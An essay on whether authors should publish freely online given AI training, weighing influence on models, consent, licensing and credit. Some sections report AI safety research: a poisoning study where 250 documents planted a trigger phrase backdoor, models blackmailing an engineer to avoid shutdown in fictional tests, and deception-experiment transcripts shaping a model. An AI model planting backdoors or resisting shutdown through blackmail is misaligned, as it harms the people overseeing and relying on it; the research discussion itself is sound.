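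If models' answers became bad enough for people to notice, some might go back to reading pages and learn more that way. But a single author can't cause that, and it would help readers only if the pages were still open to them. The tuner could refuse crawlers and keep her post free for people, so it would still be available to anyone who can find it and read English. The man in Lisbon would lose nothing if other tuners had published the same repair, but if only she had described it, the model might give him a confident guess instead.

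## What does a text do to the models that learn from it?

If the piano tuner is the only person to have described a fault, her post may determine whether a chatbot gives its user the right repair or a confident guess. Some writers go much further and think that influencing models, which they treat as part of their audience, is now among the best reasons to publish anything. But a text can also make a model worse, in which case its author might do more good by not publishing it.

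### The case for writing for models

Gwern argues that people who stay silent are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in training corpora, and he uploads code with long explanations so that later models will suit the way he works. He thinks early texts could matter most. If developers train new models on text that older models generated, a text that affects an early model might also affect its successors.

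In January 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, gave more practical reasons. He already used chatbots at least ten times as often as Google and expected other people to follow, so persuading models even slightly would extend his influence. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot why a piano key sticks, and the tuner's new post makes the correct explanation a tenth of a percentage point more common. That is 100 more correct answers a month, as many as she had readers before chatbots. But her post is unlikely to have that much effect if 999 other tuners have already explained the repair.

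Cowen also hopes for a kind of immortality, in which his descendants can ask a model what he thought. According to Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), he has posted about his life from ages four to seven so that a future AI can write a good biography of him, though the posts may not interest his human readers.

In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, Sean Goedecke mainly wants to spread ideas about working in technology, and he doesn't mind whether people find them on his blog or through a chatbot. He concedes that this makes no sense for people who sell their writing. His example is "glue work", a term for the poorly rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Tanya Reilly popularised the term in a talk, and GPT-5 now uses it when someone asks about coordination. Goedecke thinks models learn such ideas less from the original than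 from the many people who discuss it. If so, the best way for authors to reach models is to interest people first, which becomes harder as AI search takes their readers away. Authors who succeed may still get no credit, since someone can learn the term "glue work" from GPT-5 without learning Reilly's name.

Cowen suggests being nice to models in case they favour people who praise them, though he admits this is conjecture. Goedecke doubts that it works any better than being nice to Google. He recommends writing more, keeping the work free and easy to crawl, and otherwise writing as usual. That seems sensible, because nobody in this debate has tested whether praising models helps, and a style designed for models could put off the people who spread ideas by discussing them.

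### How long will a summary stay useful?

Scott Alexander responds to these hopes in *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts when he asks about a subject, and he would be pleased if it sent the next thousand people there too. But he expects models to benefit from his reviews of the evidence for only a few more years, after which they will review it equally well without him.

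One experiment suggests that models still had trouble recognising invented claims. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts how researchers announced a made-up eye condition in 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, project leader Almira Osmanovic Thunström describes how she mentioned the condition in a few blog posts and in preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed. The preprints stated that their contents were invented and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still began to suggest the condition, but only after a user had ruled out more common ones and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

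A competent reviewer of evidence would have rejected those preprints, but human researchers did no better, since a peer-reviewed article later cited the condition as real. Models have also improved. In NPR's test two years later, chatbots corrected most of the propaganda they were given, so Alexander is probably right about the direction.

His argument applies only to work that a model can redo from other texts. The chatbots that did well on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions relied on articles by reporters who had found something out. However well a model reasons, it can't work out what the tuner saw inside a forgotten make of piano if she never wrote it down. Gwern himself makes much the same distinction when he tells writers to ask whether they would still write something if they knew that a model could do it in four years. A new observation, an interview or a memory passes that test.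 A review of published studies may not, but it could still help people in the meantime.

### Do authors want to be simulated?

Alexander has no practical objection to helping models imitate him, but the idea gives him the creeps. When he asks a model to write in his style, it reproduces the habits he likes least. He sees little use even for a good imitation, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) should keep whatever is useful in his style and discard the rest. He doesn't want to be an exhibit of what bloggers were like "back when everyone was stupid".

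He is also unsure whether a reconstruction would be him, since many different people share opinions and a way of writing. Even if it were him, he might not want it, and he mentions Miguel Acevedo, a fictional man whose scanned brain other people copy and exploit.

Gwern is far more hopeful. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports his view that a future superintelligence will be able to recreate people from the records they left, probably without the same consciousness but closely enough to be worth having. The article compares writing for this purpose to Pascal's wager, the argument that a believer loses little if God doesn't exist and gains everything if he does. Someone who records herself in writing may gain an extremely long life, and otherwise she has wasted some time.

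This wager leaves out the possibility that worries Alexander, which is that someone could be recreated who would have refused it. When an enormous gain and an enormous loss are both possible, the wager can't guide a decision unless we know which is more likely, and nobody does. The American Scholar acknowledges a reverse wager, in which people who want to be forgotten should never write. Goedecke finds the prospect of being recreated hard to take seriously because his posts contain only a tiny part of his personality.

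Alexander likes the idea that a model of him might pull an AI towards his values, but he ends up rejecting it. He separates the basic values that let people with different aims live together, such as freedom and fairness, from the aims themselves. He argues that an AI would already need the basic values before it thought of consulting simulated people, and that the aims, by definition, should not be imposed on anyone. If a future AI did hold an election among everyone who had ever lived, a short list of moral opinions would make a better ballot than a lifetime of blog posts. When someone assembling great works to train an AI invited him to add a book, he could not name one.

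His distaste is reason enough for him, and no evidence could show it to be mistaken. It also gives other authors a reason not to publish their childhood memories for the sake of a simulation. But it hardly counts against a tuner's post on swollen felt, which teaches a repair and reveals little about the tuner. His reluctance to impose his values is a weaker reason for silence. A training corpus will contain somebody's aims whether or not he adds his own, and when a writer argues for hers in public, others can argue back. But Gwern overstates the opposite case when he compares writing for models to voting, because voters get one vote each, while a corpus favours whoever publishes most.

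### Can one essay change a model's opinions?

Alexander thinks that if he wrote a good argument for atheism, a model that trained on it would be no more likely to be an atheist. After a model has learned from its corpus, the developer trains it further to be helpful and safe. Alexander expects companies to use this later training to make their models neutral on religion, because it is a sensitive subject. Even if they ignored religion, the rest of the training would shift a model's religious views. He believes, for instance, that training models to be helpful pushes them towards Buddhism.

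Suppose the later training had no such effect. If a model's opinion were an average of everything in its corpus, Alexander says, his essay would have almost no influence because the corpus contains so much religious writing. Only someone who flooded the corpus, as Aaron Silverbook proposes to do with thousands of novels, would make a difference. If a model instead reasoned through the question itself, a superintelligent one would soon get beyond anything the essay could teach it. An essay can matter only if a model responds to good arguments but still needs them, and Alexander knows of no theory under which models would end up in that position.

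Gwern hopes that early influence on models will compound. The American Scholar also raises the opposite possibility, that more capable models will rely less on their training text. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that the human influence left in that case feels "uninspiring". There is little evidence for either possibility.

There is better evidence on the narrower question of how few documents can affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents designed to make a model output nonsense whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase. One hundred documents were too few to produce this behaviour, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as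 much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus weakens memorisation. The likely explanation is that the added documents all trained the model to continue after that phrase in the same way, and nothing else in the corpus trained it to continue differently. Writers have argued every position on atheism for centuries, however, so 250 new essays on it would still be a tiny minority. Souly and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that an author can change the religious views a model expresses, or even its general behaviour, with a few hundred posts. In a related experiment, further training on ordinary text also gradually weakened the effect.

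It does suggest that an author has most influence where nobody else has written. The name of the invented eye condition appeared nowhere else. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers largely to training, but she noticed them almost immediately, which points to retrieval, since training a new model takes months. Either way, a handful of pages was enough to produce those answers. If the tuner coins a name for a fault that no one has described, models may adopt both the name and her explanation. Alexander's reply works only for subjects on which there is a great deal of text or on which developers take care to train a model's views.

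### What deliberate training does differently

Developers can do much more with text than a blogger can. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Claude treated such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in science fiction might. In support, they found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

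They therefore trained an experimental model on different texts, all written by language models. Some were documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation, so the model had not simply learned the answers to the test. The benefit also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

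Models learned more from explanations than from examples. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI declined to misbehave, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the conversations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which an AI advised a person about an ethical problem worked equally well with a small fraction of the text.

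Someone who writes thoughtful essays on ethics has none of the researchers' control over training and never sees how her work affects a model, though their results might still encourage her. One part of the experiment used 12,000 stories, or about 30 million tokens, which is as much text as 29,000 posts the length of the tuner's. The stories all pushed the model in the same direction, and they were concentrated near the end of training instead of scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers could also test the model, rewrite the texts and try again. In the advice experiment, leaving out a single step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, raised the rate of misconduct to 19 per cent.

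Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered. The stories may need to depict psychologically healthy AIs, or any stories about kind AIs might be enough. They mainly tested Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models on a limited set of scenarios, and good behaviour in those scenarios doesn't guarantee it in others.

### Does writing about misbehaving AIs make models misbehave?

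If stories about good AIs improve a model, then warnings, research papers and science fiction about bad ones might do harm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus several billion tokens of machine-written documents (about 1 per cent of the total), in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

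Each version then answered 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
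|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI evidently affects how a model answers such questions. But the case against writing about misconduct is weaker than it first appears. Billions of extra tokens about bad AIs raised the rate by only six points, and had no effect in situations they didn't cover. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent doesn't show that the model is inclined to misconduct. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, but the filters took out about 9 per cent of the documents, including many that had nothing to do with misconduct, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

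The harm also did not always last. After all four versions received the same later training, the one trained on extra accounts of misconduct behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But some of the harm persisted when they added the accounts only near the end of the main training.

The effect of the good examples lasted too. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time after later training, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. So later training doesn't erase everything a model learned from its corpus, contrary to a strong reading of Alexander's reply. But the lasting effect came from billions of tokens of text. The models were also small, and choosing between two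 written options is very different from real conduct. The good examples also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by two to four points on average.

Published text can make a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says an early version sometimes behaved as though it had instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company in a published experiment on AI deception. About 150,000 transcripts from the experiment had entered the training corpus without the text explaining that the setting was fictional. Anthropic thinks the transcripts had this effect because there were so many of them and their format was distinctive. It found no sign of a broader effect on the model's conduct, and further training removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic now adds canaries, which are unique identifying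 strings, to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find them and leave them out.

An essayist who warns about AI misconduct adds only a minute part of the discussion, unlike someone who releases 150,000 near-identical transcripts. If she stayed silent, people would lose the warning. Tice and colleagues' good examples often showed an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it, so mentioning misconduct isn't harmful in itself. Adding examples of good conduct also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

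The same experiment illustrates how writing can also change models by influencing the people who train them. Tice and colleagues say their project would not have existed without essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two other writers, and they thank Silverbook's team for hundreds of thousands of stories used in some of their training. They also based test questions on published works such as *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, and generated thousands of documents for many of those questions. The essays made little difference as a few more pages in a corpus, but they led researchers to run the experiment, which is one more reason to keep such writing open to human readers.

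### When is filtering better than silence?

Some knowledge is dangerous whoever has it, such as precise technical information that could help someone cause mass harm. A developer can keep it out of a model by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that has legitimate uses but might also help an attacker. A program flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a small language model then judged the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

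The filtered models performed much worse than an unfiltered one on the hazardous subject, but just as well on tests of other abilities. The effect of filtering also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. This durability matters for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't control what people do with them afterwards.

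Filters also remove harmless writing. The search for suspicious terms alone flagged more than 8 per cent of documents, so an author whose harmless biology post contained those terms would lose her influence on the model. In the last stage of training, when a language model checked the flagged documents, the share removed fell from about 9 to 5 per cent. Anthropic has studied a less drastic method, which confines sensitive knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off.

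Filtering mainly falls short because it covers only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A chatbot with web search can therefore recover what its developer filtered out, if the page is still online. Filtering also suits facts better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a dangerous fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. They also suggest that such a tendency may even be easier to correct in a model that has seen examples of it.

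For most risky writing, it is still better for developers to filter their training data than for authors to withhold their work. A paper on a disease may help thousands of doctors, and a filter can keep it out of a model's weights while leaving it available to them. A developer can also remove every copy it finds, whereas an author who withdraws a widely copied paper removes only one. Withholding work would harm readers the most and protect them the least where the information is already in many places.

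Publishing a precise and dangerous discovery does more harm than good if nobody else has published it. The author can't count on every developer to filter it out of training data, and filtering doesn't stop search engines from indexing it or malicious people from reading it. Only she can keep it from all of them, and she loses that ability once someone copies the page.

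## Did authors who published freely agree to this use?

An author may feel that nobody had the right to train a model on her text, even if the text is safe for models to learn from. Suppose the piano tuner published her post in 2012, when few people had heard of language models. What she permitted then may differ from what she expected, and both may differ from what she would accept today. For example, she may have permitted a use she hadn't imagined, or she may now be glad of one she didn't permit.

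### What did authors permit?

An author who publishes her writing online without an open licence has permitted little beyond reading it. Courts are still deciding whether a developer needs her permission to copy it for training.

An open licence permits much more. The most popular Creative Commons licence, CC BY, allows even commercial reuse if the author gets credit, and it makes no exception for AI. PLOS, a non-profit publisher of scientific journals, has always used Creative Commons licences. Its chief executive, Alison Mudditt, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that its papers were among the earliest and largest sources of open, peer-reviewed science for AI training. She says such reuse is "precisely what CC licensing is for", and she was relieved to see PLOS named as a source because she would rather AI systems relied on reviewed research than on unvetted pages.

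Other Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or require people who adapt a work to share the result on the same terms. They offer less protection against training than an author might think. Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* explains that the organisation designed its licences not to restrict anything copyright law already allows. Where the law lets a company train without permission, the company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. Open Future's *The Impact of Share Alike/CopyLeft Licensing on Generative AI* finds share-alike conditions largely ineffective against training, partly for this reason. An author who chose a non-commercial licence to stop companies profiting from her work may therefore have meant to refuse this use without legally doing so.

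However, authors who chose an open licence may not have given up much protection. The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* suggests that ordinary copyright currently gives a work little more protection from training than a Creative Commons licence does.

### What did they expect?

The people who promoted open access to research wanted to help particular groups. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Open Access AI Conundrum* (2025) quotes a 2012 recommendation in which the European Commission hoped to help small and medium-sized companies and researchers without a university post. Specialists were already running programs over large collections of papers, so they might have foreseen that machines would one day learn from published writing, but a piano tuner with a blog had no reason to expect it.

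For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2024), Gero, Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 North American writers, including fan-fiction authors and people who publish their own work for free. Whenever the writers mentioned an audience or a reader, they meant people, and they expected those people to see a text in its context. One essayist had written online throughout several gender transitions and was comfortable with strangers finding the old work because they could see when it was written. The essayist feared that a model would lose that context and that somebody would use the result against transgender people.

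A standing permission, such as an open licence, is meant to spare people from asking, so it has to cover uses the author never thought of. Nobody could rely on an open licence if it stopped applying whenever a use surprised the author.

### Why White wants authors to stay open

White, in *Wait, not like that*, is writing for people who have had such a surprise. A Wikipedia editor discovers that somebody is selling her article as an e-book on Amazon. A photographer finds his freely licensed wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens. White understands their dismay, and the dismay of authors who find that AI companies have used their work, but she thinks the usual reactions make matters worse. Her argument runs as follows:

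1. No licence can exclude every use that its author might dislike and still be free. To get a veto over everything, she would have to reserve all rights and make each person negotiate, which favours those with time, money and bargaining power.
2. A stricter licence probably wouldn't keep AI companies out anyway, since they have also trained on works whose owners reserved all rights.
3. Paywalls, compulsory registration and tests that ask visitors to prove they are human shut out the people whom the author wanted to reach. They can also hide the work from search engines.
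4. A child who learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat has still benefited from the Wikipedia editor who explained it. The real danger is that AI companies will ruin projects like Wikipedia by raising their costs and keeping away readers who might have become editors or donors.

She concludes that authors should keep their work open and demand fair terms, including credit and payment for the infrastructure that companies use. She hopes to enforce those terms through collective bargaining, as trade unions do.

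The first step is true, but a licence can be worth having even if it doesn't exclude every unwelcome use. An author who forbids only commercial reuse still lets teachers, students and hobbyists use her work, and they may be the only users she cares about. The second step therefore matters more, because if it is right, she would lose some welcome users and gain nothing in return. The third step applies to barriers that stop people, and is weaker against a site that blocks only crawlers, if that can be made to work. The fourth depends on whether free projects are losing contributors.

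Even if every step of the argument is right, it is about what authors should do now and doesn't show that they agreed to anything. White herself published a website critical of cryptocurrency under a CC BY licence and separately asked people not to use its content in crypto projects. The licence permits that use, and she doubts that AI companies would honour such requests.

### What about credit?

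The strongest argument that authors with open licences didn't agree to training is that most of these licences require credit. An author who chose CC BY allowed others to reuse her work on the condition that they credit her. If a model explains the sticking key from its weights and names nobody, the company seems to have used her permission without meeting that condition.

A comment beneath Mudditt's article in The Scholarly Kitchen gives the standard reply that the licence requires credit for republishing a work but not for learning from it. A rival tuner who copies three paragraphs of the post into a book must name the author. The licence doesn't require this if she reads the post and explains swollen felt in her own words, though good manners suggest a mention. On this reading, a model's output would need to credit the author if it recited the post, but not if it explained the repair.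 Since models can recite very little of most texts, companies would rarely breach the condition. Developers do copy whole posts into a training corpus, but where the law allows that copying, the licence's conditions don't apply to it.

The reply answers the claim that companies routinely break the licence, but it doesn't show that authors got what they expected, because many of them care about credit for ideas as well as words. Scholars rely on citations to show where a claim came from and who deserves recognition for it. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) quotes an academic who supports open access but says it "should not mean Open to Theft of ideas or Credit".

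Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to be widely available, thinks it is impossible to give credit for works used in training. Researchers can estimate how much a document influenced an answer, but they can't trace the answer back to it as they could with a footnote. He would require credit in answers based on retrieval, where it helps users check a claim. His argument is a good reason for a library not to make credit a condition of training, but a weaker reason for developers to disregard a condition that an author has already set, since they can choose not to use the work if they can't meet its terms.

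### Does a model learn as a person does?

Hansen also compares models to scholars, who absorb facts and ideas from thousands of texts and later pass them on without remembering where each came from. Nobody thinks scholars need permission to do this. Several writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed described their own work in similar terms, and one novelist spoke of "being a link in the creative chain". Some of them felt ambivalent or even positive about training for this reason.

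Others thought the comparison left out the person. A romance novelist said that her favourite book had shaped the best one she had written, but that the influence came through her own appreciation of it. She expected ChatGPT to mimic her badly. Another writer objected that Cormac McCarthy had spent his life developing a voice that anyone can now request in one sentence.

The reasons people may learn freely matter more than whether a model learns as a person does. One reason is that life would be intolerable for readers if they needed permission to use what they had read. Another is that readers give something back, since today's apprentice may write the next guide to piano repair. A model has no life that being refused permission would limit, and the company that owns it can copy it and sell access to millions of people. But those customers are learning too, and the case for letting the man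 in Lisbon learn freely about his piano is as strong when he asks a chatbot as when he reads the post himself. The comparison with human learning therefore supports letting people learn through models more strongly than it supports letting a company profit without giving anything in return.

### May an author allow reading but not training?

Permission for one purpose often doesn't extend to another. The same romance novelist compared training to foreign rights, which publishers have to negotiate separately. An author who lets people read her work for free hasn't, by doing so, agreed to let a company train a model on it.

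This argument suits an ordinary web page better than one with a CC BY licence, whose author permitted far more than reading. And even an ordinary page leaves its readers free to use the facts in it for any purpose, including purposes the author dislikes. But the staff member who wrote Creative Commons' statement, a lawyer and writer, warns against treating the limits of copyright as the limits of ethics. The fact that nobody can own an idea doesn't mean that every way of taking it is acceptable. The statement proposes four kinds of limit on reuse:

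- credit for sources;
- an obligation on people who extract knowledge to leave it available for others to extract;
- financial support for producing knowledge;
- a ban on some harmful uses.

To keep such limits from multiplying, it suggests asking whether each one would concentrate power further or spread it more widely.

Hansen opposes most such limits, at least when libraries and archives impose them. He mainly criticizes a University of Virginia protocol that would let an archive order the destruction of a model trained on its material. He points out that libraries don't ask a biographer to surrender her book if they later dislike it. A library that treated commercial users differently would have to find out who everyone was and what they intended. A small research group might give up because of the paperwork, though a large company's lawyers could handle it. A library that hoped to sell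 access to AI companies would also have a reason to stop offering it free to everyone else.

Both sides want to protect people with little power, so they disagree mainly about whom a restriction would stop in practice. Hansen's prediction seems right for rules that require a negotiated contract. It is less convincing for a request that applies only to companies above a certain size, though someone would still have to enforce it.

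His argument also applies less well to authors than to libraries. A library looks after other people's work and has a duty to its users, but an author has no duty to publish. The tuner was free to keep her post private, so surely she may offer it to some people and not others. Even Hansen accepts restrictions on particular records that could endanger someone.

If authors may refuse, companies need a way to ask them, but many now assume agreement unless a site opts out. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that this puts the work of refusing on authors, who can't find every copy of their text or contact every developer. They also object to asking for a single yes or no at the training stage, because a yes covers everything anyone will ever do with the model. They would rather check an author's conditions each time a user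 asks for something based on that author's work. They work for Sony, whose music business has an interest in such controls. These checks might suit a request for a song in a living singer's style, but they would do little for the tuner, because a user asking about sticking keys wouldn't mention her.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) sets a higher standard for consent. People must first understand how a company will use their contribution, then be free to refuse, and finally have some influence over what happens to it. Hardly anyone who published on the open web before 2022 understood how a company would use their writing, so by this standard most authors didn't consent, whatever their licences allowed.

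### Are AI companies free riders?

The complaint against AI companies need not depend on whether authors consented. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) centers on a comparison with the landowners who enclosed England's common land between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had held rights to graze animals and collect firewood there, and most lost them when the land became private property. Williams, who works at the Harvard & Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that AI makes a similar seizure of shared knowledge possible for the first time. Before AI, film-makers could profit from Sherlock Holmes, but nobody could turn most of human culture into a product.

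He calls AI companies "incomparable defectors" because they take from a commons for private gain on a scale nobody has matched. He notes that paying people to write the training text would cost developers more than any other part of building a model. He estimates that contributors have received low billions of dollars, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, while AI companies hope for revenue in the trillions. Comparing past payments with hoped-for revenue exaggerates the imbalance. But the settlement was for books, so it did little for people who write blogs or edit Wikipedia.

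The comparison with land is imperfect, because villagers lost access to an enclosed field, whereas a post stays online after a company trains on it. Williams accepts that the two work differently, but he thinks the greater threat is to the volunteers who maintain the commons, because people send them too much generated material to check. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with a language model's help, and arXiv has limited how often people can submit papers.

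Williams also considers the reply that AI companies give something back. Their models have produced what he calls a "staggering array" of new mathematical results, which anyone can build on. One could compare the companies to fertiliser manufacturers, who make money by helping farmers grow more. He answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the sellers of AI are trying to make fortunes.

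This answer is weak because a theorem is just as useful to mathematicians if the company behind it wanted to get rich. He could say instead that the benefits and burdens fall on different people. A new theorem doesn't pay for Wikipedia's servers or help its editors remove bad articles. The theorem would be no less valuable, but this would explain why Wikipedia's editors might still have a grievance.

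Taking without contributing also isn't enough to make a company's conduct wrong. Nearly everyone who reads Wikipedia takes without contributing, and the editors are happy for them to. The objection to an AI company is stronger because the company can raise a project's costs, draw away its future volunteers and easily afford to help. It applies most clearly to a company that crawls heavily, pays nothing and omits links, and much less to one that pays for Wikimedia's data feed and sends readers to its sources. The objection can apply even if every author gave permission, and a company may have trained on somebody's work against her wishes however generously it supports the commons.

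### What authors say they want

Surveys seem to show that almost all writers oppose training without consent and payment. In the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation*, 96 per cent said that companies should obtain writers' consent and pay them, and 3 per cent accepted training without either. The statement combined consent with payment, so the result doesn't show how many would accept one without the other. The respondents were also members of an American professional body, many of whom sell books for a living.

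According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, authors in a British survey didn't necessarily oppose training, but 96 per cent wanted fair payment, 91 per cent wanted to be asked for permission and 87 per cent wanted credit. If these figures cover the same people, at least 5 per cent wanted payment but didn't insist on permission. The survey came from ALCS, which collects licensing fees for writers and so has an interest in the result.

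Scholars are a better guide to free publication, because few of them write for money. In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors whether they would support licensing their books for training. Just over 850 replied, about one in seven, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Brand and colleagues sorted the written answers and found that half supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, usually payment and reliable credit. About 10 per cent were undecided. Only 3 per cent would accept use with no conditions, and another 3 per cent asked only for credit. One of those who set no conditions hoped to join the "written legacy with or without my name attached". However, the question was about licensing books still in copyright, and respondents disagreed about whether a book that is free to read is also free to use for training.

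Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 paid writers, designers and programmers, recruited through personal contacts and a freelancing site, for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training on their work, and all wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job. Some didn't want credit because they thought their names meant nothing to the public, thought the credit belonged to their employer, or feared being blamed if somebody used a model to make something offensive.

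Several people in the study were more protective of personal projects than of paid work. One designer didn't much care what happened to designs he made for his employer but said he would be "mad" if a company trained on something personal. People may give work away because it means a lot to them, so sharing it for free doesn't show that they don't mind what happens to it.

Fan-fiction authors write stories about other people's characters, usually for no money, and post them for fellow fans. Many were dismayed to learn that their stories were in collections used to train language models. Lawyers for Archive of Our Own, the largest site for such stories, told the U.S. Copyright Office that fan authors should be able to opt out. Fan authors themselves borrow characters without asking, but they normally acknowledge the original and share the result with one another. Gero and colleagues found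 that writers expected a similar sign of respect from anyone who built on their work, even if it was only a person's admiration.

For *FICSIM*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked fan authors individually for stories to test how well software recognises similarities in fiction. They wrote through the Archive, promised not to train models on the stories and let authors withdraw at any time. They gathered 90 stories before the site mistook their repeated invitations for spam and suspended their account. No developer could ask by hand for permission to use billions of pages.

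Opposition is firmer in some groups. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that its participants all regarded any use of a language model as plagiarism. Their main ethical complaint was that developers had trained models on pirated books, which is different from objecting to the use of work an author chose to publish freely.

### Do people object to reuse, or to AI?

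None of these surveys asked authors how they would feel if people made the same use of their work. Song, Zhu and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment published in October 2026, *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, though with workplace expertise instead of published writing. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work, such as negotiating a discount or rating an employee's performance, and used software to turn the answers into reusable advice. They asked each person whether an organisation could keep the material for others to use, telling a random half that the users would be other professionals and the other half that they would be AI systems.

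Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 in the second. The difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. Those asked to share with other professionals more often mentioned wanting to help. Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

Participants also rated how seven promises would affect their willingness, from 1 (much less willing) to 7 (much more willing). Credit averaged 6.1 in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Being able to correct or withdraw a contribution averaged 6.0 and 5.3. This second result is weaker, because one gap of that size among seven comparisons could be a coincidence.

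People evidently feel differently about AI, yet about three-quarters of the AI group still said yes. This is consistent with surveys in which nearly everyone demands consent, since people who insist on being asked may well agree. The professionals may have been more willing than authors would be, because the material came from an hour's paid exercise, or less willing, because sharing their skills with a machine could mean training their own replacements.

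The evidence suggests that most professional writers want to be asked, and that many scholars would agree if certain conditions were met. But none of these studies sampled bloggers, forum users and Wikipedia editors as a group, though they supply much of the free web, so we can tell very little about what someone like the tuner would say.

### Is it a harm if the author loses nothing?

Suppose a developer trained on one of the 90 fan-fiction stories despite the promise. The author would lose no readers, she was earning nothing from the story, and the model would barely change. She would still have a legitimate complaint, because she relied on that promise when she handed over the story.

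Whether the breach also harms her depends on what makes a life go well. If only her experiences matter, it does her no harm unless she finds out. If it also matters whether others respect her wishes about things important to her, she is worse off even if she never finds out.

An author is not wronged every time someone uses her work in a way she dislikes. The tuner may hope that nobody uses her post to argue against buying old pianos, but a critic who does so has not wronged her, because anyone who publishes an explanation has to accept that readers will draw their own conclusions. An author who merely dislikes the thought of training is in much the same position. Her complaint is stronger if she refused in advance and the developer ignored her, or if the text is intimate. One writer told Gero and colleagues about a colleague whose book included accounts of assault, and described the survival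 of those words inside a model as "literal haunting". It would be strange to call this trivial because no sales were lost, but also strange to react the same way to the use of instructions for easing a piano key.

The tuner neither consented nor refused in 2012, because she didn't know there was anything to refuse. If she publishes another post today, she knows that crawlers will probably fetch it. Knowing this isn't the same as agreeing to it, just as parking on a street with many thieves isn't the same as giving away the car. But it does let her count her own feelings among the harms before she decides whether to publish.

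Those feelings vary widely. One novelist who had never used a language model was delighted to have influenced how "this machine thinks" and considered it a better place in history than an encyclopedia entry, so for her, training is a benefit of publishing. An author who would hate having her work used this way is harmed even if she never loses a reader. That harm may justify demanding that the company stop, but it doesn't reduce what the man in Lisbon gains when a chatbot tells him how to fix his piano.

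## What can an author legally forbid?

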